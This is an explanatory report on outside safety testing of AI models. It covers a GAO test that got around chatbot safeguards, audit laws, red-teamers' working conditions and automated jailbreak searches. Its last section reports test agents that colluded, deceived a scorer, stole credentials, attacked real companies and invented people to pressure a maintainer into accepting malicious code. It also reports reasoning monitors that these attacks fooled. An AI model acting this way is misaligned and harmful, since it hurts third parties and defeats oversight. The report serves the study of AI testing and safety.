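After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO picked the four most popular platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, based on usage statistics, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). It then randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter from A to D, so the public summary doesn't show which company's chatbot produced which plan.

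GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours, with specific targets, times and methods. Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing, deleting information or suspending accounts, but GAO staff got around them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were workable. The companies generally said they would keep improving safety.

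The test is good evidence that a patient person can get past the safeguards on popular chatbots, but much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots would help a real attacker. GAO says the platforms assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months, but the published summary describes no comparison group working without AI. Four attempts are also too few to estimate a reliable success rate, and because each platform received only one scenario, the results can't support a ranking of the companies.

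GAO's independence limited it to testing products the public can buy, so it learned nothing about the underlying models or products still in development. A private tester who used the same method would also have little legal protection.

### What the law now requires

Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using computing power above a very high threshold. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Similar laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide.

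The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, deals with some parts of independence better than others. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Auditors must be able to see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat factories did. The developer may also forbid auditors to take notes or remove documents. It publishes the audit report with its own redactions, which it has to justify, and the state also receives a redacted copy.

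An auditor under this law examines whether the company has followed its published safety framework and met its reporting duties, and how good its internal controls are. The audit isn't a red-team test, because nobody has to attack a model. The act defines catastrophic risk as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without human supervision, or a model escaping control, and it excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere. GAO's scenarios, an ordinary bomb and a human attack on the grid, seem to fall outside that definition. A developer could therefore pass its Illinois audit while its chatbot still produces plans like the ones GAO obtained.

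The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks. Companies must give the evaluators deep access, including to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code exempts models already shown to be comparably safe and companies that cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could become an easy excuse while qualified evaluators are scarce.

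The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. But since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Of the outside checks discussed here, these powers come closest to letting someone act on a bad result, and they apply to models already on the market.

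| | Illinois audit | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2028 | Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Binding? | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Voluntary, as one way to comply with a binding law |
| What outsiders examine | The company's compliance and internal controls | The model's most serious risks |
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer |
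| Main gap | No duty to attack the model | Exemption if no evaluator is available |

### The case for controlled access

AI companies have good reasons to restrict outside testers. A model without safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands, and Anthropic has had lapses on its data-work vendors' platforms and in outside organizations' test environments. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, which competitors would like to know. Companies that have no duty to invite investigators might stop inviting them if every investigation ended in a damaging report.

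Critics answer that the last argument is a reason to make access compulsory. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for the restrictive terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence." The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

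The companies' security concerns are legitimate, but they justify fewer restrictions than the companies impose. Having investigators work on the company's premises, as METR did, protects transcripts and models. The company doesn't also need to choose which dates they examine or make the final decision on redactions. A regulator with security clearance could decide whether a passage contains a real secret, and the investigators could then publish the rest without worrying about whether the company would invite them back.

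### Who would qualify as an auditor?

Few organizations would meet the Illinois requirements today. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of the most advanced models. Latham & Watkins expects accountants and compliance consultants to lack the technical knowledge, and AI safety researchers to lack audit experience or sufficient institutional independence. It suggests that cybersecurity auditors might acquire the necessary AI expertise by 2028.

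Companies that sell red-teaming know the subject, but many have financial ties to the developers they would audit. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so Scale could hardly audit Meta independently. Gray Swan's public record shows no such obvious barrier, but it relies on the leading developers as sponsors and customers. The bill does not define "financial interest" or say whether a firm that earns much of its revenue from testing a developer's models may also audit that developer. Congress faced the same problem in accounting after the Enron scandal, and in 2002 it barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

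METR comes closer to being an auditor on money and expertise, but its footnote shows that it would have to stop caring whether companies liked it. It would also need many more people, since three investigators spent six days on one incident and an audit covers a year of a company's conduct.

The law applies to only a handful of developers, so an auditor who specializes in this work will have very few clients and will be hurt by losing one. Illinois could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. It already plans to charge large developers fees to cover administering the act. But assignment only helps if there are several competent auditors, and in late 2026 it would be hard to name three.

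## What are the working conditions of AI red-teamers?

An AI red-teamer's working conditions depend mostly on their contract and the content they work with. Employees of large developers have steady salaries, while freelancers at data-work vendors can lose a project overnight, and bounty hunters can spend weeks on an attack and earn nothing. The security profession had similar inequalities before AI red-teaming existed. But penetration testers seldom have to pose as white supremacists, so the security profession's experience is much less useful for understanding the strain that such content causes.

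Outsiders know little about AI red-teamers' work because employers keep it confidential. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 22 practitioners, partly because there was little chance to watch red-teamers at work. Most of the other evidence comes from small studies, court filings and job advertisements, and much of it concerns data workers, only some of whom do red-teaming.

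### From salaries to pay by the task

There seems to be no good survey of what salaried AI red-teamers earn, only figures like the one in Learn Prompting's advertisement. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees have job security but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Companies have compensated some outside experts with AI model usage credits, job opportunities or prestige instead of money.

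Freelance rates are easier to find, although they cover expert work on AI models in general, such as grading answers. In October 2026, US recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A month later, Malone reported in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) that platforms such as Mercor offered other professionals $100 an hour or more. Judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous takes much the same skill from a doctor as grading its answers, so red-teaming in such fields may pay similar rates.

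Work that doesn't require membership in a profession pays less and can end without warning. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them," 2026) follows a copywriter, identified as Katya, who had lost work to AI. She answered an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour and ended up at Mercor, which required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Hundreds of people on her project were writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and criteria for judging answers. Managers would not name the client. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later, while she was saving for a deposit on an apartment. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call scheduled 45 minutes after she was due to sign.

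Katya's project was not red-teaming, but AI companies have used the same kind of workers for red-teaming. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who do better-paid AI training work as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with side jobs, and new graduates who can't find work. July AI's job advertisement *AI Red Teamer* asks for writers, storytellers and creative thinkers, who come from much the same group. People with few alternatives have little power to bargain over notice periods or turn down disturbing assignments.

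Low rank can also make the job harder. *Organization Matters* cites a tester at an outsourcing firm in China who described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. On the fifth day of one test, he said, his boss hinted that the defenders should win. Another interviewee described a red team of four part-time interns. The paper draws on 17 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such teams are.

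### What bounty hunters already knew

Security has relied on freelancers for years. *Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens, 2022) examines the working lives of bug bounty hackers and describes them as gig workers with insecure jobs. It draws on more than 40 interviews, according to SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University. The publisher's summary, quoted in the blog post *An Examination of the Bug Bounty Marketplace* (2022), says that bounty programs welcome a diverse workforce but deny it the job security and access that core security staff have.

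In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), 16 bug hunters named flexibility as a benefit and five named stress and uncertainty as a drawback. Those who complained said they could put in a lot of effort for no pay, lose to whoever reported a bug first, or fail to convince a manager that the bug was valid. Four hunters kept a full-time job outside bounties for financial stability. One hunter thought he could make more than $150,000 a year from bounties but did not consider it worth the instability.

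Bounties for jailbreaks have concentrated the money among even fewer people, because they often guarantee nothing for partial success. Prize money in Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 averaged $162 per participant, but nearly everyone received nothing.

Geography partly explains why people accept these odds. In Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs*, Katie Moussouris and Ryan Ellis say that bug bounty hunters tend to live in less wealthy countries, where a dollar goes further. Moussouris would prefer companies to hire and keep their own bug finders, because ever-larger payments for one-off work eventually make it hard to recruit top talent. AI companies face the same choice, since the best jailbreakers may earn more from prizes and contracts than from a job.

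### Lawsuits by data workers

Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, recruits workers through a platform called Outlier. In December 2024 a former worker, Steve McKinney, sued Scale in California. He alleged that it had misclassified him as an independent contractor and had promised him $25 to $40 an hour before an algorithm reduced his pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker* adds that Scale allegedly reduced or refused pay when a task ran past its time limit, and paid nothing for reading instructions or attending required training.

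These terms can lower a worker's effective hourly pay. For example, a worker on $30 an hour might spend 40 minutes reading instructions and then 80 minutes on a task with a one-hour limit. If Scale pays only for that hour, the worker earns $15 an hour, a dollar below California's minimum wage at the time. Time limits can also affect safety. McKinney said that workers had too little time to draft good answers to questions about self-harm and violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024).

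On January 17, 2025, six people who had worked through Outlier brought a class action, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, over psychological harm. They say they had to write prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without adequate support, according to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, reports that they also allege the companies did not accurately disclose how disturbing the work would be. Writing prompts about abuse to see how a model responds is a large part of red-teamers' work, though the plaintiffs did not have that job title.

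Scale replied that it complies with the law, warns workers about sensitive content, lets them opt out at any time and gives them access to wellness programs. It also said it does not take projects that may include child sexual abuse material. The two sides disagree about facts that could be checked in records, such as what the warnings said and whether people who opted out kept getting work.

Clarkson Law Firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers* shows that the same firm brought both McKinney's case and the January class action, so the suits are not independent evidence. But *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, by the campaigning nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes similar pay cuts for tasks that run over time. AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 contractors who worked for Outlier or its competitors.

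In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes workers at Google's parent company, has worked on the issue with the nonprofit TechEquity. Their Communications Workers of America report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, lists low wages, unpaid training, sudden loss of work and a lack of mental health protection. It also acknowledges that workers value flexible hours, which is the vendors' best argument for contract work. But a company can let people choose their hours and still pay for all of them, including training.

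Surveillance is another source of conflict. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under European data protection law, alleging that Outlier unlawfully monitors its workers (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*). Companies have good reason to record what testers ask the model, since an attacker could pose as a red-teamer, but that risk does not justify tracking everything else testers do on their own computers.

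### Is pretending worse than watching?

Gillespie and colleagues also compare red-teamers' health risks with those of content moderators. Moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder from what they saw, and some sued. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle one of the lawsuits. Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will likewise pass red-teaming to outside vendors, often overseas, before anyone has studied its effects on workers.

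*When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse and colleagues, argues that red-teaming carries a risk beyond those of content moderation. Moderators review abuse that others produced, while red-teamers have to imagine it, ask for it and keep the conversation going, sometimes in the role of the abuser. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor." They cite studies in which veterans who had killed someone reported more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen.

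Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can be stressful even though red-teamers don't kill anyone and know that they are talking to a machine. They point to a virtual reality experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated student when she answered questions wrongly. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the student wasn't real. The effect was weaker when they could only read her text, which suggests that testing a chatbot is less stressful than testing a realistic image or voice generator. The Chinese interviews support this, since testers found images and videos especially hard to deal with.

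### What red-teamers report

Research on red-teamers began only recently. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a workshop whose themes included red-teamers' labor and well-being. The organizers, who included staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, noted that few if any studies in their field had examined red-teaming itself.

Alice Qian Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research conducted one of the first studies of these conditions, which Zhang led. Between June and August 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or did red-teaming, and interviewed 22 (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024, *AURA*). Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees were red-teamers. Several reported guilt, and the better they were at getting harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One survey respondent compared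 the job to "scarring" the brain "for money." A tester who used a ready-made list of prompts found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this."

The red-teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most of the 67 people surveyed spent 30 to 40. Across the whole group, people who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43), though this doesn't prove that the hours caused the poor sleep. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. When Zhang and colleagues took their findings to workshops with 14 people, moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values, was among the problems participants were least likely to endorse. But only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester.

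The best evidence that red-teaming itself causes distress comes from South Korea. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on. Each spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice, and they judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful. The participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

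Participants' distress and negative emotions each rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect. They also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or shame. Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and taking part gave participants a sense of empowerment.

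The Korean study had no control group, so an ordinary conversation about the same prejudice might have upset people too. The researchers measured distress immediately after the task, and nobody later reported lasting distress. They had also excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, so other groups might react more strongly. Still, a single session had a clear effect, and people who were upset often wanted to continue. Anthropic surveyed workers in an early red-teaming project, who generally felt positive about the task, but the Korean results show that enthusiasm doesn't rule out harm.

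Managers can make the burden of red-teaming less equal. In *Organization Matters*, a woman at a Chinese technology company says that men had once done most of the testing for AI pornography. After some complained about how it affected them, managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more "stable." Another tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health." The account of the shift to women comes from one company, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women.

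Researchers don't yet know whether AI red-teaming causes long-term harm to workers. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) assessed content moderators through clinical interviews, which are more reliable than questionnaires. It concludes that moderation may put some of them at higher risk of mental health problems but does not claim to prove causation. The researchers warn that red-teaming could have similar effects if companies don't design the work to prevent them. Nobody has yet published a comparable clinical study of AI red-teamers.

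### Which remedies fit which harms?

The contracts common in the security industry would solve many of the problems with pay. A consultancy charges clients for planning a test and writing the report as well as for the attacks. It usually employs its testers, so they still get paid when a project ends early. A data-work vendor could pay people for time spent on instructions and training, and compensate them when it cancels a project. Bounty programs could guarantee smaller payments for partial jailbreaks, though hunters who found nothing would still go unpaid.

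Security's rules of engagement could also help with disturbing content if they let testers stop to protect themselves as well as the client's systems. Kim and colleagues promised participants full pay even if they quit, and one person ended the task ten minutes early. Without such a promise, a freelancer who has the right to opt out may lose income by using it.

The security profession offers less guidance on handling the strain of playing an abuser, so Pendse and colleagues draw on occupations that have dealt with similar problems for longer.

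| Trade | What it has in common with red-teaming | What red-teamers could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing violent or cruel characters | A separate account or alias for testing, and a group discussion afterward to help people leave the role |
| Therapists | Facing harm that never runs out | A varied mix of assignments |
| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing scenes | A personal list of warning signs, and limits on exposure |
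| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Smaller images, muted sound, and paid support from experienced colleagues |

These proposals are plausible, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers. Evidence from moderators suggests that counseling alone may not be enough. In one study they cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed. People who were already struggling may have been more likely to seek help, which would hide any benefit of the services.

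AI companies have adopted some protections. OpenAI's guidance on outside red-teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes a student project in several countries whose organizers warned participants in person about distressing images and gave them a list of outside support services. This offered some protection but left students to find help on their own, whereas Kim and colleagues had trained staff watching for distress during the session.

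Even when support is available, some people can't or don't use it. One participant in the AURA study said well-being sessions were "not for vendors." After the 2023 contest at DEF CON, the organizers pointed out that nobody had used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid therapists because of stigma or because they don't recognize that they need help.

Confidentiality makes it harder for colleagues to support each other, especially freelancers who never meet. Pendse and colleagues point out that a nondisclosure agreement normally covers the attacks a tester finds but may not cover how the work felt. Companies could remove the doubt by stating in the contract that testers may discuss how the work felt, which would let testers from different employers talk to one another about it.

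Pendse and colleagues also suggest an organization like SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which could bargain for paid recovery time and provide health insurance to people who move between employers. Actors qualify for the union's insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. A red-teamer paid $45 an hour would need to work 612 hours, or about fifteen weeks full-time, to earn that much, which is difficult when a project can end after two days.

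## What changes when AI agents do the attacking?

AI agents can try thousands of attacks without a person typing any of them. That makes flaws easier to find, but people then have to check more reports and watch the agents. Bug bounty programs in security are already struggling to handle the extra reports. In 2026, agents that testers had assigned to hacking exercises also broke into real companies. Agents may take over much of the beginners' work in AI red-teaming before the field has a career ladder.

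### Machines and people against the same safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on one chip. OpenAI tested the resulting jailbreaks on CyberGym, a set of multi-step hacking tasks that gave the safeguards many chances to intervene. The best jailbreak barely affected the model's skill: with blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

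Four outside firms spent more than a month on the same problem, combining human experts with automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. In April, AISI had found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, and it succeeded on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final fix worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

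The contest between a few experts and 80 years of computing wasn't even, because AISI had information that real attackers don't get. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. AISI also uses automated attacks, and in February 2026 it introduced a technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, had already found much the same attack as the human winners of the company's 2025 hackathon.

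Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison in which people and machines get the same model, access and budget, and one judge counts the distinct jailbreaks each side finds. The budget matters. If a GPU hour costs one or two dollars, OpenAI's search cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million. That would pay an expert on $200 an hour for 3,500 to 7,000 hours, more than the 183 people in Anthropic's 2024 bounty spent in total.

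AI agents have an advantage on tasks a computer can score, such as hacking, but biology tests still depend on a virologist's judgment.

### Bounties with too many reports

Finding vulnerabilities has become much easier. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing verified 129,000 of them in four months. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities found through the project are rated critical or high severity so far, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. The company thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. It has an interest in reporting a large number, but even the verified total is far more than the software's maintainers are used to handling.

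Many of those maintainers are volunteers. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and each report can take two to eight hours to review. Reviewing 200 reports would take one person 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed the project's bug bounty after a flood of reports.

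The volume of fabricated reports is one reason some companies have suspended their bug bounty programs, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In March, Google stopped accepting AI-generated reports to its bounty for open-source software. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), many contained an invented way to trigger the bug or described a bug with little effect on security, so Google began to demand stronger proof. Google's objection was to the quality of the reports, since it was also contributing to a separate program that uses AI to secure open-source code.

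Google has also temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that bounty, according to a notice in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The cause may again be poor reports, or Google may have more real bugs than its staff can fix. Requiring stricter proof would help with poor reports but not with a backlog of real bugs, which shrinks only when someone fixes them.

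Bounty programs continue, and Google paid out $17 million in 2025, more than double the figure four years earlier. But bounties pay for finding flaws, and companies now need more help checking and fixing them. OpenAI's public safety bounty already rewards some of this work, since its top reward goes to reports of severe, consistently reproducible flaws that include clear recommendations for fixing them.

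Jailbreak bounties are even more vulnerable to this problem, because jailbreaks are harder to confirm than software bugs and an agent can reword one a thousand times overnight.

### How test agents reached real companies

Developers measure a model's hacking skill partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Testers usually switch off the model's safeguards. In 2026, agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked real systems.

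On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues, whom OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that many agents had received an impossible task by mistake and started looking for ways to cheat. These agents noticed signs of others in a shared store of software, and one set up a message board. About 1,200 agents joined it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

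The agents quickly worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained the flags. Many tried to deceive the scorer, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments for the others. To learn how the scorer worked, they searched for login details to Hugging Face, where they expected to find records of other runs. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and by July 11 they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They took part even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

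OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company explained that an outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Each of three models behaved differently:

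- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company, recognized that the company was real, and continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. The model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
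- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.

In that first account, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, but it later changed its mind. Anthropic (2026) reran the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop, which had looked reassuring in July, may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

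Anthropic now blames two faults in the models, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no others as serious.

AISI's case is the most awkward for anyone who hoped independent testers would be more careful. From July 25 to 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs of a hacking exercise, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic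 and shut down the runs within an hour, and they found no evidence of real-world harm. A week earlier, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | Through a previously unknown vulnerability | Through a connection left open by mistake | AISI allowed it |
| Problem with the task | Many tasks were impossible | Some targets were unreachable, and the prompt set no limits on where to look | Some prompts wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution |
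| Most serious result | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers | Models took data and login details from real companies | An agent tried to deceive a maintainer into accepting malicious code |

### Rules of engagement for an agent

The rules of engagement for a human penetration tester can be only a few pages long, because the tester already knows that companies outside the scope are off limits and that breaking into one could lead to prosecution. Anthropic left much of this unstated in its exercises. AISI also had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, explaining that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with safety training.

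The practices that Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow include these:

- Run the exercise in a sealed environment, with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
- Make sure that the task has a solution.
- Write the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still holds if someone misconfigures the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.
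- Monitor the agent while it works, and end the exercise and alert a person if it leaves the agreed scope.

Clear instructions would have prevented some of the harm. When Anthropic added clues to the Opus 4.7 records indicating that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But the OpenAI agents already knew they were out of bounds. Making tasks solvable is also only a partial remedy, since some of AISI's agents strayed even when they had everything they needed to finish the exercise properly.

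That leaves containment and monitoring as the main safeguards. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior when the company tested them on these incidents. A different kind of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward for recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Monitors therefore need evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as the network traffic through which AISI discovered its own problem.

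Some newer models behave more safely than their predecessors, and others less safely. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later Claude models did so about 30% of the time. But AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

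Kahn reported that Gray Swan requires a person to operate each agent. That rule is sensible for a contest, but it would not work for a test like OpenAI's. If one person could watch ten agents, 10,000 agents would need 1,000 people, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. Developers testing on that scale will have to rely on software that blocks an action first and then calls a person.

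Laws have not yet been adapted to AI agents that go beyond their authorized targets. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* warns that an agent a company uses to attack its own systems may also attack its suppliers, who never agreed to a test. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes intentional access, so the tester might avoid prosecution, but the injured company could still sue for negligence. After the summer of 2026, a tester who left an agent's internet access open would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

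The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that the affected organizations had not detected the activity. Testers therefore need to check for victims and notify them. Anthropic identified its three incidents on July 24 and notified the organizations on July 27, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account. It attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A contract for this kind of test should say which side checks the network, who watches the run, and who pays if an agent gets out of the test environment.

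### Supervisors, or no beginners?

One forecast is that human red-teamers will become supervisors who assign work to agents, limit what they may do and judge what they find. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, similarly says that security work is increasingly about which powers an agent has and which actions need approval. Security's history offers some support for the forecast, because penetration testing kept growing as an occupation after Nmap and Metasploit automated much of its routine work. But those tools mostly ran checks and attacks that people had already written, whereas agents can devise their own.

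Supervision may not employ many people, either. When Anthropic searched its 481 million records, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed nearly 400 working years to do that review at five minutes per record. People are also not always the better judges. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed training exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

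The competing forecast is that entry-level work will disappear before a career ladder exists, and there is already considerable evidence for it. Hobbyists in 2023 learned on simple jailbreaks, which automated tools now try first. There are fewer capable contest players, some software bounties that newcomers could enter have closed, and Anthropic's Red Team access tier is open only to organizations. Newcomers working alone therefore have fewer places to practice.

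This second forecast is more convincing for jailbreaking and prompt injection, where a machine can often tell whether an attack worked. It matters less for biology, because virologists bring skills they learned elsewhere.

Both forecasts could come true, which would be a problem for employers. Someone has to notice when an agent's explanation for attacking a real company doesn't make sense, and people usually learn to do that by attacking systems themselves. Gray Swan's beginner challenges and training certificates provide some of that practice. But contest players and bounty hunters earn nothing while they learn, and they accept this partly because they might get an easy win. If machines take the easy wins, AI companies will probably have to pay people to practice.
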